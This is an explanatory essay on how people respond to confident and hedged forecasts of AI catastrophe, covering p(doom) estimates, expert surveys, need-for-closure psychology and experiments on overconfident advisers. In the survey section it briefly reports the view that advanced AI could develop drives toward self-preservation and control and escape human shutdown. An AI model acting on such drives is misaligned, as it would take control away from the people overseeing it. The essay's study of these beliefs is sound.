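# How the Public Receives Speculative Claims about Advanced AI Risk, and Why Confident Forecasts Appeal

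## What speculative claims about advanced AI are and how they are put to the public

In the debate about AI's dangers, "advanced AI" means AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Some researchers, including several who build such systems, warn that it could kill everyone or permanently take control of the future away from humanity. Other researchers think the danger is negligible. Until 2023 this was mostly an argument among specialists. That year hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and the argument has since reached newspapers, legislatures and opinion polls. The public now hears confident forecasts in both directions and has little means of checking them.

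A *speculative claim* is a claim about the future that rests mostly on argument, because there are no past cases to count and no feedback before the event. A meteorologist who gives rain a 10% chance, by contrast, can count how often it rained after similar mornings, and learns the next day whether it rained. Nobody can check a forecast of AI catastrophe in these ways, because humanity has never built machines more capable than itself, and a catastrophe might leave nobody to learn from it. Laboratory tests and trends in what AI can do provide some evidence, but it takes argument to get from that evidence to a prediction of extinction or safety. A speculative claim can still be true, and the flat denial that AI will ever endanger humanity is speculative for the same reasons.

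Some related claims, such as forecasts of when AI will master a given task, are regularly tested against what happens. Kestin and Soares (2026) point out in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* that AI systems became good enough to win the International Mathematical Olympiad over a decade before forecasters expected. This is a reason to distrust long-range forecasts of AI's abilities, but it has much less bearing on whether very capable systems would harm anyone.

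### The forms a claim takes

Most public claims about AI catastrophe come in one of four forms.

- **A probability.** In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, gave a chance of more than 10% that AI "could kill all humans" within the next decade, according to a BBC report that readers could find in Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026). People in the field call such a number a *p(doom)*: a person's probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe.
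- **A date**, or *timeline*: a forecast of when AI will reach a given level of ability. On the forecasting website Metaculus the median date for general human-level AI moved from 2039 to 2031 between 2023 and 2025, as Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.
- **A detailed scenario**, such as AI 2027, a 2025 report by the nonprofit AI Futures Project, which Axios' *First look* (2026) describes as predicting dire outcomes.
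- **A flat conditional claim**, such as the title of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

Timelines, scenarios, conditional claims and estimates of p(doom), the probability of an AI catastrophe, are hard to compare. A timeline gives a date for when AI will gain an ability, and a further argument is needed to get from that ability to harm. A scenario of ten steps, each 90% likely given the ones before it, has only about a 35% chance of happening exactly as written, though it may be meant as one route among many. A conditional claim gives no probability that its condition will be met. Someone who thinks superhuman AI would kill everyone with 95% probability, but sees only a 20% chance of anyone building it, has a p(doom) of about 19%, leaving aside other routes to catastrophe.

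Reassuring claims take the same forms. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists risk estimates for two computer scientists, under 0.01% for Yann LeCun and 99.9% for Roman Yampolskiy. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) lists common objections drawn from interviews with AI experts. One, that human-level AI is too far away to worry about, is a timeline. Another, that people can always turn off an AI if it behaves badly, is an unqualified conditional.

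Even numerical claims lose detail when they are reported to the public. The headline of CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) omits the ten-year window in Hubinger's forecast. *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives 10–25% as the p(doom) of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. But Amodei was estimating the chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", as quoted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), and that could well include disasters that most people survive.

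Other warnings don't include a number. In 2026, the safety researcher Paul Christiano, whose p(doom) is 46% according to *The AI Risk Spectrum*, spoke of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). One reader may take "meaningful" to mean 2% and another 50%.

### Probability, confidence, precision and calibration

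Suppose Ann says, "I am certain the risk is about 10%," and Ben says, "I'm not sure, but I'd say 90%." A listener who judges by tone could be more worried by Ann, although Ben's estimate is nine times hers.

The *stated probability* is the chance a forecaster gives to an event, which is 90% for Ben and 10% for Ann. *Expressed confidence* is how sure a speaker sounds of the forecast, whatever probability it contains, and Ann sounds surer than Ben. A person can be certain of a low probability, just as anyone who has examined a fair ten-sided die is certain that the chance of rolling a three is 10%. Ben might be less sure because he gives equal weight to an argument that puts the risk at 99% and another that puts it at 81%. If he must make a single decision today, he should use the average, 90%. His doubt affects how far the estimate might move next month, and so how much effort it is worth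 putting into learning more. Nobody can examine future AI the way one examines a die, which is a reason to be suspicious of Ann's certainty, though her 10% may still be a sensible estimate.

*Precision* is how narrow a forecast is. A single year is more precise than a range of years, and "10%" is more precise than "10–25%". Precision is different from confidence, though the two are easily confused. A speaker can be entirely sure that human-level AI will arrive between 2030 and 2100 because the range is so wide. A narrower forecast based on the same knowledge is less likely to be right.

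In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models, the systems behind chatbots, for the probability that AI causes extinction or a similar disaster, and for a 90% interval around it. When he increased the models' reasoning from medium to maximum, the estimate barely moved, but the top of the interval rose by 2.7 percentage points, making the answer less precise.

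How alarmed a speaker is about a risk is separate from the probability they give it. In The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, a research scientist at Google DeepMind puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more and calls that "ridiculously high". Another speaker could cite the same estimate to reassure people.

*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. A well-calibrated forecaster's 10% events occur about one time in ten. Measuring calibration takes many forecasts, so a listener cannot judge it from a single one, and a one-off event provides little evidence even afterwards. Suppose Ann and Ben both mean the next ten years, and the ten years pass safely. Ann gave that outcome 90% and Ben gave it 10%, so it counts nine to one in Ann's favour, which is decent evidence but well short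 of a refutation of Ben. If humanity goes extinct, nobody will be left to compare the forecasts. In advance, a listener can at best look at a forecaster's record on other questions and hope that the skill carries over.

### What experts answer

The usual reference point for expert opinion is still an October 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. In it, 1,321 researchers gave a probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%, but the mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very high answers. In Kauk's analysis of the same data, the middle 90% of answers run from 0% to 70%. A journalist can therefore correctly write either that the typical AI researcher sees a one in twenty chance of catastrophe or that researchers on average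 see about a one in six chance.

Wording also affected the answers, especially for dates. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines could do so for every *occupation*. The combined forecasts reached a 50% chance in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations. The researchers do not know why the dates differ so much when the questions look nearly equivalent. Answers about extinction varied less with wording. Two other versions of that question also had medians of 5% or 10%, and between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome that bad. Grace and colleagues caution that their respondents are experts in AI research but may lack skill at forecasting.

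AI Impacts, the group behind the series, ran the survey again in 2024 and said in its methods *FAQ* that results would come soon, but Kauk was still using the 2023 answers as his human benchmark in November 2026. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports the newer survey closest in size and population. It analyses answers from 4,260 researchers in the summer of 2024. One question asked what single thing about AI most worried them. Only 3% named existential risk, and another 4% named alignment and control, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. Malicious use was the most common answer, at just under 11%.

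O'Donovan and colleagues see this as correcting the prominence of extinction in public debate. They also object to asking researchers for probabilities, because it treats them as having special knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain and varied their views are. That seems a fair criticism of headlines based on a median, but less fair of the underlying answers, which ranged from 0% to 100%. The two surveys don't conflict, since a researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry most about disinformation, which is already here. Grace and colleagues' own respondents rated eleven scenarios and were most concerned about the spread of false information.

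More recent surveys have used different questions. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) reports a Delphi study from late 2025, in which experts answered over several rounds and could revise their views in between. Under business as usual, the 272 participants gave 18 of 24 types of AI risk more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. A financial loss above $100 billion counted as catastrophic, so these figures are not comparable to a 5% chance of extinction. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. In 2023, 35% of Grace and colleagues' respondents had said that slower progress would make them most optimistic. Opinion may have shifted, but the two surveys used different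 questions and samples, so they are only weak evidence of a shift.

Field surveyed 111 AI experts to find the reasons for the disagreement. Their answers fell into two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool. They believed that future systems will have no goals of their own, that humans can switch them off, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. The other group saw AI as an uncontrollable agent that will develop drives towards self-preservation and control. On a five-point scale of agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated, safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. The clusters are tendencies, and many respondents held views from both. About 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least about a fifth must have agreed with both.

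Field suspects that much of the scepticism comes from not knowing the safety literature. Of the whole sample, 63% had little or no familiarity with "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation. Those who knew the term were less likely to call the risks overstated. The correlation is weak (r = −0.23), and the causation could easily run the other way, since people who find the danger implausible have little reason to read about it. Only about 10% of the people Field invited took part, and most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship programme that funded the work. The clusters are still useful because two experts with opposite risk estimates may be picturing different machines, which a listener can't tell from the estimates alone.

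Someone who asks a chatbot the question will get a narrower range of answers than human experts give. The middle 90% of the language models in Kauk's study gave answers between 3.5% and 15.8%, with a median of 10%. Kauk thinks these judgements are unlikely to be independent, and 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. The models' answers may suggest a consensus that the human experts do not have.

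### What a claim can change in its hearers

*Uptake* means the changes a forecast causes in the people who hear it. Researchers measure at least five such changes, and a message can affect one without affecting the others.

- **Belief** is the probability the hearer gives to the event. Kestin and Soares, who surveyed the audience of a talk that Soares gave at Harvard about his book, borrowed the extinction question from the 2023 survey. They added an instruction to assume that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, which makes it a conditional question and probably pushes the answers up.
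- **Sureness** is how firmly the hearer holds that belief. Kestin and Soares measured it separately, on a scale from a pure guess to a firm, unchangeable view.
- **Priority** is how the problem ranks against others. The common test is agreement with the 2023 statement that set AI extinction risk beside pandemics and nuclear war.
- **Policy support** is what the hearer wants governments or companies to do. Americans want AI development slower but do not want it stopped, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a report on a September poll.
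- **Action** is what the hearer does. A colleague of Hubinger's at Anthropic resigned over similar concerns, as CBS News reported. A smaller step is to sign something: in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

A person may put the chance of human extinction from AI at 5% both before and after a lecture, but be much surer of that estimate afterwards. Given the stakes, 5% is enough to make extinction the top priority. Another person's estimate may rise from 5% to 50%, and they may still do nothing because there is nothing obvious to do. A study that measured only these estimates would miss the first person's change in confidence and overestimate how much the second person's behavior changed.

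The possible reasons people accept a claim are also hard to separate. An alarming book combines arguments, a high estimate of the risk and a confident tone, and its readers chose it for their own reasons. A confident sceptic's newspaper column mixes the same kinds of influence. Asking readers afterwards what they believe shows only the combined effect, not how much comes from the content of the claim, the speaker's certainty or the reader's motives.

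## The theory of wanting a definite answer, and of wanting a particular one

Someone who hears a forecast of AI catastrophe may want a definite answer, whatever it is, or a particular answer, such as that everything will be fine. Psychologists call the first desire the *need for closure* and study the second as *motivated reasoning*. Someone with a strong need for closure should find any confident-sounding forecaster appealing, whether the forecast is extinction or safety. Someone who wants good news should prefer the reassuring forecaster, whether or not that forecaster sounds confident.

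### The need for closure

The social psychologist Arie Kruglanski defined the need for closure in 1990 as a desire for "an answer on a given topic, any answer", rather than confusion and ambiguity. Kruglanski and Webster built a general theory on this idea in *Motivated closing of the mind* (1996). They treat the need as both a trait and a state, since some people consistently have more of it than others and circumstances can raise it in anyone.

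The need for closure rises when thinking becomes harder or less pleasant. *Motivated Shield From Chronic Noise Environment*, a study of noise and wellbeing at work, lists noise, fatigue and time pressure as causes. Viola and colleagues (2015) add boredom in *Need for Cognitive Closure Modulates How Perceptual Decisions Are Affected*. They describe a continuum from a strong need for closure to a strong need to avoid it, and say that a person's position depends on the benefits and drawbacks they see in having an answer. A doctor with a full waiting room gains a lot by settling on a diagnosis. A juror who is afraid of convicting an innocent person may want to keep the question open as long as possible.

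A strong need for closure has two effects, which Kruglanski and Webster call urgency, the tendency to get an answer as soon as possible, and permanence, the tendency to keep it for as long as possible. People with this need *seize* on early information that allows a judgement, then *freeze* on that judgement and pay little attention to what they learn afterwards. For example, someone who has never thought about AI risk might hear on the radio that superhuman AI will kill everyone. If they badly want closure, they may accept this at once and dismiss the sceptic on the next programme. If the sceptic had come first, the same person might have settled on the opposite view and dismissed the warning.

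People with a high need for closure are sometimes lazy thinkers, but *Unraveling Uncertainty* (Kossowska, Szumowska and colleagues, 2024) reviews experiments in which they worked harder than others. In Viola and colleagues' experiment, participants watched clouds of moving dots and judged which way most of the dots were going. Those with a high need for closure took longer to decide, especially when a correct answer earned money. In another series of experiments, participants had up to 25 reasoning problems to solve, and after the sixth they could press a button to declare their goal achieved. A higher need for closure was associated with less effort and worse scores, except among people who cared about getting a high score. When the researchers removed the button, it was associated with more effort and much better scores.

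Kossowska and colleagues conclude that people who want certainty use whatever method they expect to provide it. They take a shortcut if they trust it, and otherwise they may search widely and think carefully. So someone with a high need for closure would accept the first confident forecast of AI's future only if it seemed a trustworthy way to end the uncertainty. Someone who distrusts every forecaster might read a great deal instead.

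### What the scale measures

To measure the trait, Webster and Kruglanski introduced a 42-item questionnaire in *Individual differences in need for cognitive closure* (1994). People rate how much they agree with statements covering five aspects of the need. Most of the examples below come from *Ambiguity and uncertainty tolerance, need for cognition, and their association with stress*, which used the scale with Italian doctors.

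- Order and structure: "I like to have a plan for everything and a place for everything."
- Predictability: "I dislike unpredictable situations."
- Decisiveness: "I usually make important decisions quickly and confidently."
- Discomfort with ambiguity: "I don't like situations that are uncertain."
- Closed-mindedness: "I do not usually consult many different opinions before forming my own view."

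Adding up the answers makes sense only if the five aspects belong together. In 1997 Steven Neuberg, Nicole Judice and Stephen West argued that they do not, because the decisiveness items formed a separate factor unrelated to the other four aspects. Two people with the same total could therefore be quite different. They also argued that the scale was hard to distinguish from an existing measure of the need for structure. Kruglanski, Atash and colleagues (1997) replied in *Psychological theory testing versus psychometric nay saying* that both findings were compatible with their theory. They may be right about the theory, but their reply leaves open what a total score means. *The Need for Cognitive Closure Scale* (2002) reports that a two-factor structure also fitted best in Polish, Flemish and Korean samples.

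Roets and Van Hiel (2011), in *Item selection and validation of a brief, 15-item version*, give what seems to be the best explanation, which is that the original decisiveness items asked about the *ability* to decide when they should have asked about the *need* to. A calm, experienced surgeon who doesn't especially dislike open questions could still truthfully say that she makes important decisions quickly and confidently. In 2007 they replaced these items with new ones, including one about "dying to reach a solution very quickly" when confronted with a problem. With the new items the scale measured a single dimension, and Kruglanski and his co-authors later accepted the revision as an improvement.

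Many researchers now use a short version of the scale. Roets and Van Hiel built it from the answers of 1,584 people, taking three items from each aspect. It correlates with other traits almost exactly as the full scale does. When 93 people filled it in twice, a month apart, their scores correlated at 0.79, which suggests that the trait is fairly stable.

The short scale gives a single score and does not separate seizing from freezing, although in theory the two affect newcomers and people with settled views differently. A 14-item scale from 2005 by Antonio Pierro and Kruglanski, which *Psychometric Properties of the Need for Cognitive Closure Scale* describes, has seven items for urgency and seven for permanence, so it would suit a study of AI forecasts better. Experiments that raise the need by hurrying people have a different problem. Time pressure also reduces mental capacity, as *Search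 for Expectancy-Inconsistent Information Reduces Uncertainty Better* points out, so a hurried person might take the first answer because they can't think of another, whether or not they want a definite answer. Questionnaire studies avoid this problem because they don't hurry participants. Webster and Kruglanski found the same effects with the questionnaire as earlier researchers had found by changing people's circumstances, which gives some reason to think that motivation matters as well as capacity.

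### Persuasion with and without prior information

If people seize and then freeze, a high need for closure should make them easy to persuade before they have formed an opinion and hard to persuade afterwards. Kruglanski, Webster and Adena Klem tested this in 1993, in *Motivated Resistance and Openness to Persuasion in the Presence or Absence of Prior Information*. Their participants discussed a legal case in pairs and tried to agree on a verdict.

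The researchers varied what participants knew beforehand. When participants already had information that supported an opinion, those with a high need for closure were harder to persuade than those with a low need. When they had no such information, those with a high need were easier to persuade.

This reversal is the best evidence for the theory, because simpler explanations account for only half of it. If people with a high need for closure were just stubborn, they would resist persuasion whether or not they had information. If they were just distracted, and so worse at spotting flaws in an argument, they would be easier to persuade in both cases. But the experiments date from a period when social psychology relied heavily on small samples, and many such findings have since proved weaker or absent in larger studies. The setting also differs from hearing a forecast about AI, because mock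 jurors have to agree on a verdict with the person in front of them, while a reader can put down an alarming article and remain undecided.

### Wanting a particular answer

Kruglanski calls the desire for any answer a need for *nonspecific* closure, and the desire for one particular answer a need for *specific* closure. The need for specific closure is close to what other psychologists call motivated reasoning. The handbook chapter *Motivated thinking* makes the same distinction between directional goals, such as believing that one is intelligent or that one's friends are kind, and nondirectional goals, such as reaching a clear decision or the most accurate conclusion possible.

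The classic account of directional goals is Ziva Kunda's 1990 review, *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*. She argued that people tend to reach the conclusions they want, but only when they can build a case that seems reasonable to them. They do this mostly by searching memory selectively and applying stricter standards to unwelcome evidence. On this account, wishes influence belief most when the evidence is open to interpretation. People can therefore believe what they want about AI catastrophe more easily than about something they can observe directly, such as whether it is raining, because most of the evidence about AI catastrophe is argument and a respected expert can be found for nearly any conclusion.

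How people respond to a forecast about AI can depend on whether they want a definite answer or a particular one. The same is true of a patient waiting for a biopsy result. If she mainly wants the waiting to end, either a benign or a malignant result will bring some relief, and an inconclusive one will be maddening. If she mainly wants to be healthy, a malignant result is the worst, and an inconclusive one at least leaves room for hope.

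| Forecast | Does it settle the question? | Do most hearers want it to be true? |
|---|---|---|
| "Superhuman AI will kill everyone" | Yes | No |
| "AI will never be a threat to humanity" | Yes | Yes |
| "There is a serious risk, but nobody knows how large" | No | No, though it leaves room for hope |

A confident dismissal of the danger appeals to both motives, so it is hard to tell which one led someone to accept it. It is easier to narrow down the reasons when people accept a confident forecast of catastrophe even though they would much rather it were false. Ordinary wishful thinking can't be the reason, but possible reasons include the need for closure and finding the arguments convincing. They may be right to find the arguments convincing, just as someone who dismisses the danger out of wishful thinking may turn out to be correct.

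Hearers vary a lot in what they want, however. Hardly anyone wants to die, but plenty of people might want a forecast of catastrophe to be *accepted*. It would vindicate a campaigner who has warned about AI for ten years, and give somebody who already dislikes technology companies a new reason to dislike them. An investor or an engineer at an AI company has reasons to want the forecast dismissed. A study of motivated reasoning about AI therefore has to ask people what they want to be true rather than infer it from the forecast. *On pessimism aversion in the context of artificial intelligence* (2025) begins to do this by measuring "AI pessimism aversion", roughly a reluctance to entertain bleak accounts of where AI is going. The researchers expected this to be related to a general dislike of risk, but found the two to be more or less independent. So asking how cautious people are in general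 is probably a poor way to find out who would rather not hear bad news about AI.

### Who wants science without caveats

No published study appears to have measured people's need for closure and then shown them forecasts of AI catastrophe, so applying the theory to such forecasts means inferring from research on other topics. The two closest pieces of evidence are about science news and chatbots that decline to answer.

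Ratcliff, Harvill and Wicke (2023), in *Understanding public preferences for learning about uncertain science*, surveyed 2,008 American adults, about half of whom had no education beyond high school. They measured the need for closure with the 15-item scale and developed a separate questionnaire to measure four preferences for how to hear about science: *complete* reports that include caveats and limitations, *preliminary* findings, *streamlined* reports with the caveats removed, and only *established* science. The table shows how strongly each preference correlated with the need for closure and with deference to science, meaning a readiness to let scientists decide what is best.

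| Preference | Need for closure | Deference to science |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| Preliminary | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| Streamlined | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Established | 0.38 | 0.13 |

As the theory implies, people with a high need for closure were more likely to want streamlined reports and established science. The relationship is moderate, with the need for closure accounting for about 10% of the variation in the preference for streamlined reports and 14% for established science.

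More surprisingly, the same people were also slightly more likely to want caveats and preliminary findings. Ratcliff and colleagues suggest that the need for closure may make people want scientific information of every kind. That would fit Kossowska and colleagues' view that people who want certainty sometimes search harder for it. Another possible explanation is that some people tend to agree with any statement on a questionnaire. Agreement raises scores on both questionnaires, so this habit would raise all four correlations. It would not explain why two of them are so much larger than the others, so the need for closure is probably still linked to wanting certainty.

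Need for closure correlates most strongly with the "established" preference. People who score high on that preference agree with statements such as "Scientists should only share findings that are certain and proven beyond a doubt". Nobody has proven beyond doubt that AI will destroy humanity, or that it won't. A reader with a high need for closure might therefore reject a confident forecast as premature once they notice that experts disagree about it. A confident forecast has an advantage with such readers only if they take it for settled knowledge.

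These figures also do not show that the public at large wants certainty. On a five-point scale, the average score was 4.0 for wanting complete reports and 3.4 for wanting streamlined ones. But the survey asked people what they prefer, and people may sincerely say that they like caveats yet believe a confident report more readily than a hedged one.

Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, studied how people respond when they receive no answer. They showed 599 American adults 18 questions with replies from an AI system. Some replies were true, some were false but plausible, and for most participants two or four were refusals to answer. Participants rated their satisfaction with each reply, the accuracy of each answer, and the system overall. They had also completed a six-item measure of the need for closure.

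On average, participants liked true answers best, then false answers, and refusals least, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones. Their need for closure made no difference to this ranking. The gap in satisfaction between answers and refusals was 1.96 points on a five-point scale for people with a low need and 1.93 for people with a high need. This seems to count against the theory, since a refusal offers about as little closure as a reply can. But unexplained refusals averaged about 1.2 on a scale that starts at 1, so people with a high need for closure had little room to rate them lower.

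The need for closure did matter on other measures, which had more room to vary. People with a high need gave lower overall ratings to systems that refused. They were also worse at telling true answers from false ones, rating true answers 0.72 points more accurate than false ones, compared with 0.93 points for people with a low need. This would fit with their seizing on whatever answer was in front of them, although the study did not test why the gap was smaller. General-knowledge questions are also an easier test than forecasts of AI's future, because they have correct answers that somebody can look up.

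### Predictions for AI forecasts

The theory's clearest implication is that people who have no view about AI risk and a high need for closure should tend to adopt the first confident forecast they meet, whether it is a warning or a dismissal. A researcher could test this by showing newcomers a confident warning and a confident dismissal in random order. Those with a high need for closure should end up closer to the forecast they saw first, and those with a low need should be less affected by the order. If high-need newcomers ended up closer to the warning in both orders, seizing and freezing would not explain the result.

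Among people who already have a firm view, a high need for closure should reduce the effect of any new forecast that contradicts it. This applies both to someone convinced of doom who hears a good argument for safety and to a sceptic who hears a good argument for danger. Well-informed people also have good reason to change their views less than newcomers do, because one more argument adds little to the many they have already considered. A test of the prediction therefore has to compare people who are equally informed but differ in their need for closure.

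Hedged forecasts should do worse with people who have a high need for closure, but the kind of hedging matters. Ann, who is certain that the risk is about 10%, gives a definite answer to people who want to know the size of the risk, but leaves open whether humanity will survive. Ben, who says "I'm not sure, but I'd say 90%", is less definite about the size of the risk but comes closer to saying whether humanity will survive. The theory does not specify which question a listener wants closed, so an experiment would have to vary the stated probability and the expressed confidence separately to find out.

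The theory is most often invoked to explain how people respond to crises, where it is also hardest to test. A serious AI accident or a sudden wave of layoffs would put many people under stress and time pressure, which should raise the need for closure across the population. Kossowska and her colleagues found some relevant evidence when they measured the same people's religious attitudes in the weeks before the November 2015 terrorist attacks in Paris and again within a week afterwards. Anxiety and religious orthodoxy had risen, while a more open and questioning form of religiosity had not changed. The attacks probably caused the change, but the study had no comparison group living through an ordinary month to confirm this.

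Wider research on religion suggests that a crisis may polarise people rather than drive them all towards the most alarming forecast. The need for closure correlates with both religious orthodoxy and dogmatic atheism. In an experiment that Kossowska and colleagues describe, reminding people of their own death increased belief in God among believers and strengthened atheism among non-believers. An AI crisis might similarly make worried people more certain of catastrophe and sceptics more certain that the panic is overblown, with newcomers following whoever reaches them first.

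Kossowska and colleagues report that a high need for closure can lead to *more* open-minded thinking when people lose confidence in their own knowledge or feel that they have lost control, because the old shortcuts no longer seem reliable. A crisis could easily have this effect. This exposes a weakness in the theory, which can explain opposite reactions to an AI accident. If people cling to their views, that can be explained as freezing, and if they start reading widely, as distrust of simple strategies. The theory is testable only if researchers say beforehand which reaction they expect and why.

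To separate the need for closure from motivated reasoning, an experiment needs at least four messages: a confident and a hedged forecast of catastrophe, and a confident and a hedged forecast of safety. The researchers would measure each participant's need for closure beforehand and ask which outcome they hope for and which side they want to win the argument. If the need for closure matters, high scorers should favour both confident messages over both hedged ones by a wider margin than low scorers do. If people believe what they want to, their hopes should predict which direction they accept, however sure the speaker sounds. Both effects could occur at once. An experiment that compared only confident and hedged warnings could show whether high scorers have a stronger preference for confident warnings, but not whether they also have one for confident reassurance.

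### Deferring to a confident speaker as sensible inference

A rival explanation requires none of these motives. People who know a subject well are often surer of their answers than people who don't, so a listener who cannot judge the arguments may reasonably give more weight to the surer speaker. Psychologists call this rule of thumb the *confidence heuristic*. Suppose a listener found that, on subjects they could later check, confident speakers were right 70% of the time and hesitant speakers 55%. The listener would be foolish to ignore confidence on a new subject unless they had reason to think it was different.

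Speculative claims seem to be different. People who forecast AI catastrophe have had no feedback to teach them when to be sure, so their confidence may reflect temperament more than knowledge. Missing this fairly subtle point is an understandable error in reasoning, and a listener can make it without craving certainty.

Ratcliff and colleagues' survey provides some support for both explanations. The wish for streamlined reports correlated about equally with deference to science (0.32) and the need for closure (0.31). People may want the caveats left out because they trust scientists to have dealt with them already, and the need for closure explains that preference no better than deference does. The wish to hear only about established science correlated much more strongly with the need for closure (0.38) than with deference (0.13), so trust in experts explains it much less well.

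Nahar and colleagues tested whether people give more credit to a system's answers when it sometimes admits that it can't answer, since such admissions could suggest that it is careful. Participants rated the answers of refusing systems as no more accurate than those of a system that always answered. This is only weak evidence against the view that people reason well about confidence, because half of the answers from the refusing systems were false. The refusals weren't a sign of care, and a perceptive participant would have been right to ignore them.

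The two explanations' predictions differ more clearly when listeners learn about the speaker's track record. Suppose a researcher tells them that only eight of the forecaster's twenty confident predictions came true. Listeners who took confidence as a sign of knowledge should now largely disregard this forecaster's confidence. Those who mainly wanted the question settled should find the forecaster harder to give up, particularly if the researcher has also put them under time pressure and nobody else is offering a definite answer.

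## Experiments on advisers who sound sure or unsure

Psychologists have mostly studied confident advisers using everyday forecasts, such as whether a share price will rise or how many points two basketball teams will score. Researchers vary how sure an adviser sounds and sometimes tell participants who was right. None of these experiments concerned AI, but they are still the best evidence on whether people follow the confidence heuristic, the rule of thumb that a surer speaker knows more, and on when they stop following it.

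### A preference for the overconfident adviser

Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, found evidence for the confidence heuristic in three experiments. They showed college students the forecasts of two fictional financial advisers, who each gave the chance that various stocks would rise. The moderate adviser was reasonably well calibrated. The extreme adviser always leaned the same way, but with forecasts about 15 percentage points further from 50%, so a 65% chance of a rise became 80%. Both advisers called the direction correctly for 18 of 24 stocks.

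In all three experiments, the students tended to prefer the extreme adviser. About two thirds would rather hire that adviser, according to Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001). The students also thought the extreme adviser knew more, and in the third experiment they wrongly believed that this adviser had called more stocks correctly.

Whether the preference itself was a mistake depends on how much the overconfidence worsened the forecasts. The usual measure is the *Brier score*, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A lower score is better, and someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25.

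Suppose an adviser gives ten events a 90% chance each, and six of them happen. The adviser was off by 0.1 six times and by 0.9 four times:

(6 × 0.1² + 4 × 0.9²) / 10 = 0.33

An adviser who said 60% each time was off by 0.4 six times and by 0.6 four times:

(6 × 0.4² + 4 × 0.6²) / 10 = 0.24

So the overconfident adviser did worse than someone who knew nothing and always said 50%. More generally, if a forecaster repeats the same probability *f* and a fraction *q* of the events happen, the score is *q*(1 − *q*) + (*f* − *q*)². The second term, the penalty for poor calibration, is zero for the 60% adviser and 0.3², or 0.09, for the 90% adviser.

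The extreme adviser in Price and Stone's experiments was penalized much less. Both advisers got 18 of 24 stocks right, or 75%. If the moderate adviser had said 75% each time and the extreme adviser 90%, their penalties would have been about 0.19 and 0.21. Students who watched the results come in one at a time would have seen the extreme adviser come closer to the truth on every stock except the six that both got wrong. Preferring that adviser looks like a small, easy mistake. Believing that the extreme adviser had got more stocks right is harder to excuse.

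Such a preference gives advisers a reason to exaggerate. In *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*, Radzevick and Moore (2011) ran experiments in which advisers tried to sell their advice. In one experiment advisers competed for customers, and in another the researchers paired each adviser with a customer. Advisers were overconfident in both, and their overconfidence helped them sell, but they were more overconfident when they had rivals. A third experiment showed that competition increased overconfidence even when some advisers were better than others.

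People who comment publicly on AI also compete for readers, airtime and funding. If the same pressure applies to them, the forecasters the public hears most will sound surer than forecasters in general, whether they are warning or reassuring.

### What happens when listeners can check

Listeners may do more than follow a rule of thumb. *The benefits of knowing what you know (and what you don't)* (MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney, 2008) argues that people presume a speaker is well calibrated until they get evidence either way, and then judge the speaker by how well confidence matched accuracy. This *calibration view* makes the same prediction as the confidence heuristic when listeners have no way to check. But if listeners discover that a confident speaker and a hesitant speaker made the same error, the calibration view predicts that they will trust the confident speaker less than the hesitant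 one.

Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007), in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, found this reversal in two experiments, which Jarrett (2007) describes in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*. In the first, 48 students read a courtroom transcript about a campus theft. A witness who was absolutely sure seemed more credible than one who admitted uncertainty. In half of the transcripts, however, the witness put the thief's departure an hour and a half too early, and readers of those versions found the sure witness less credible than the unsure one.

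In the second experiment, 103 participants heard from two witnesses who disagreed about a car accident. At first they believed the confident one. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about their own activities earlier that day, they found the unconfident witness more credible. The errors had no direct bearing on who caused the accident, but participants apparently took them as evidence of how far to trust each witness's confidence.

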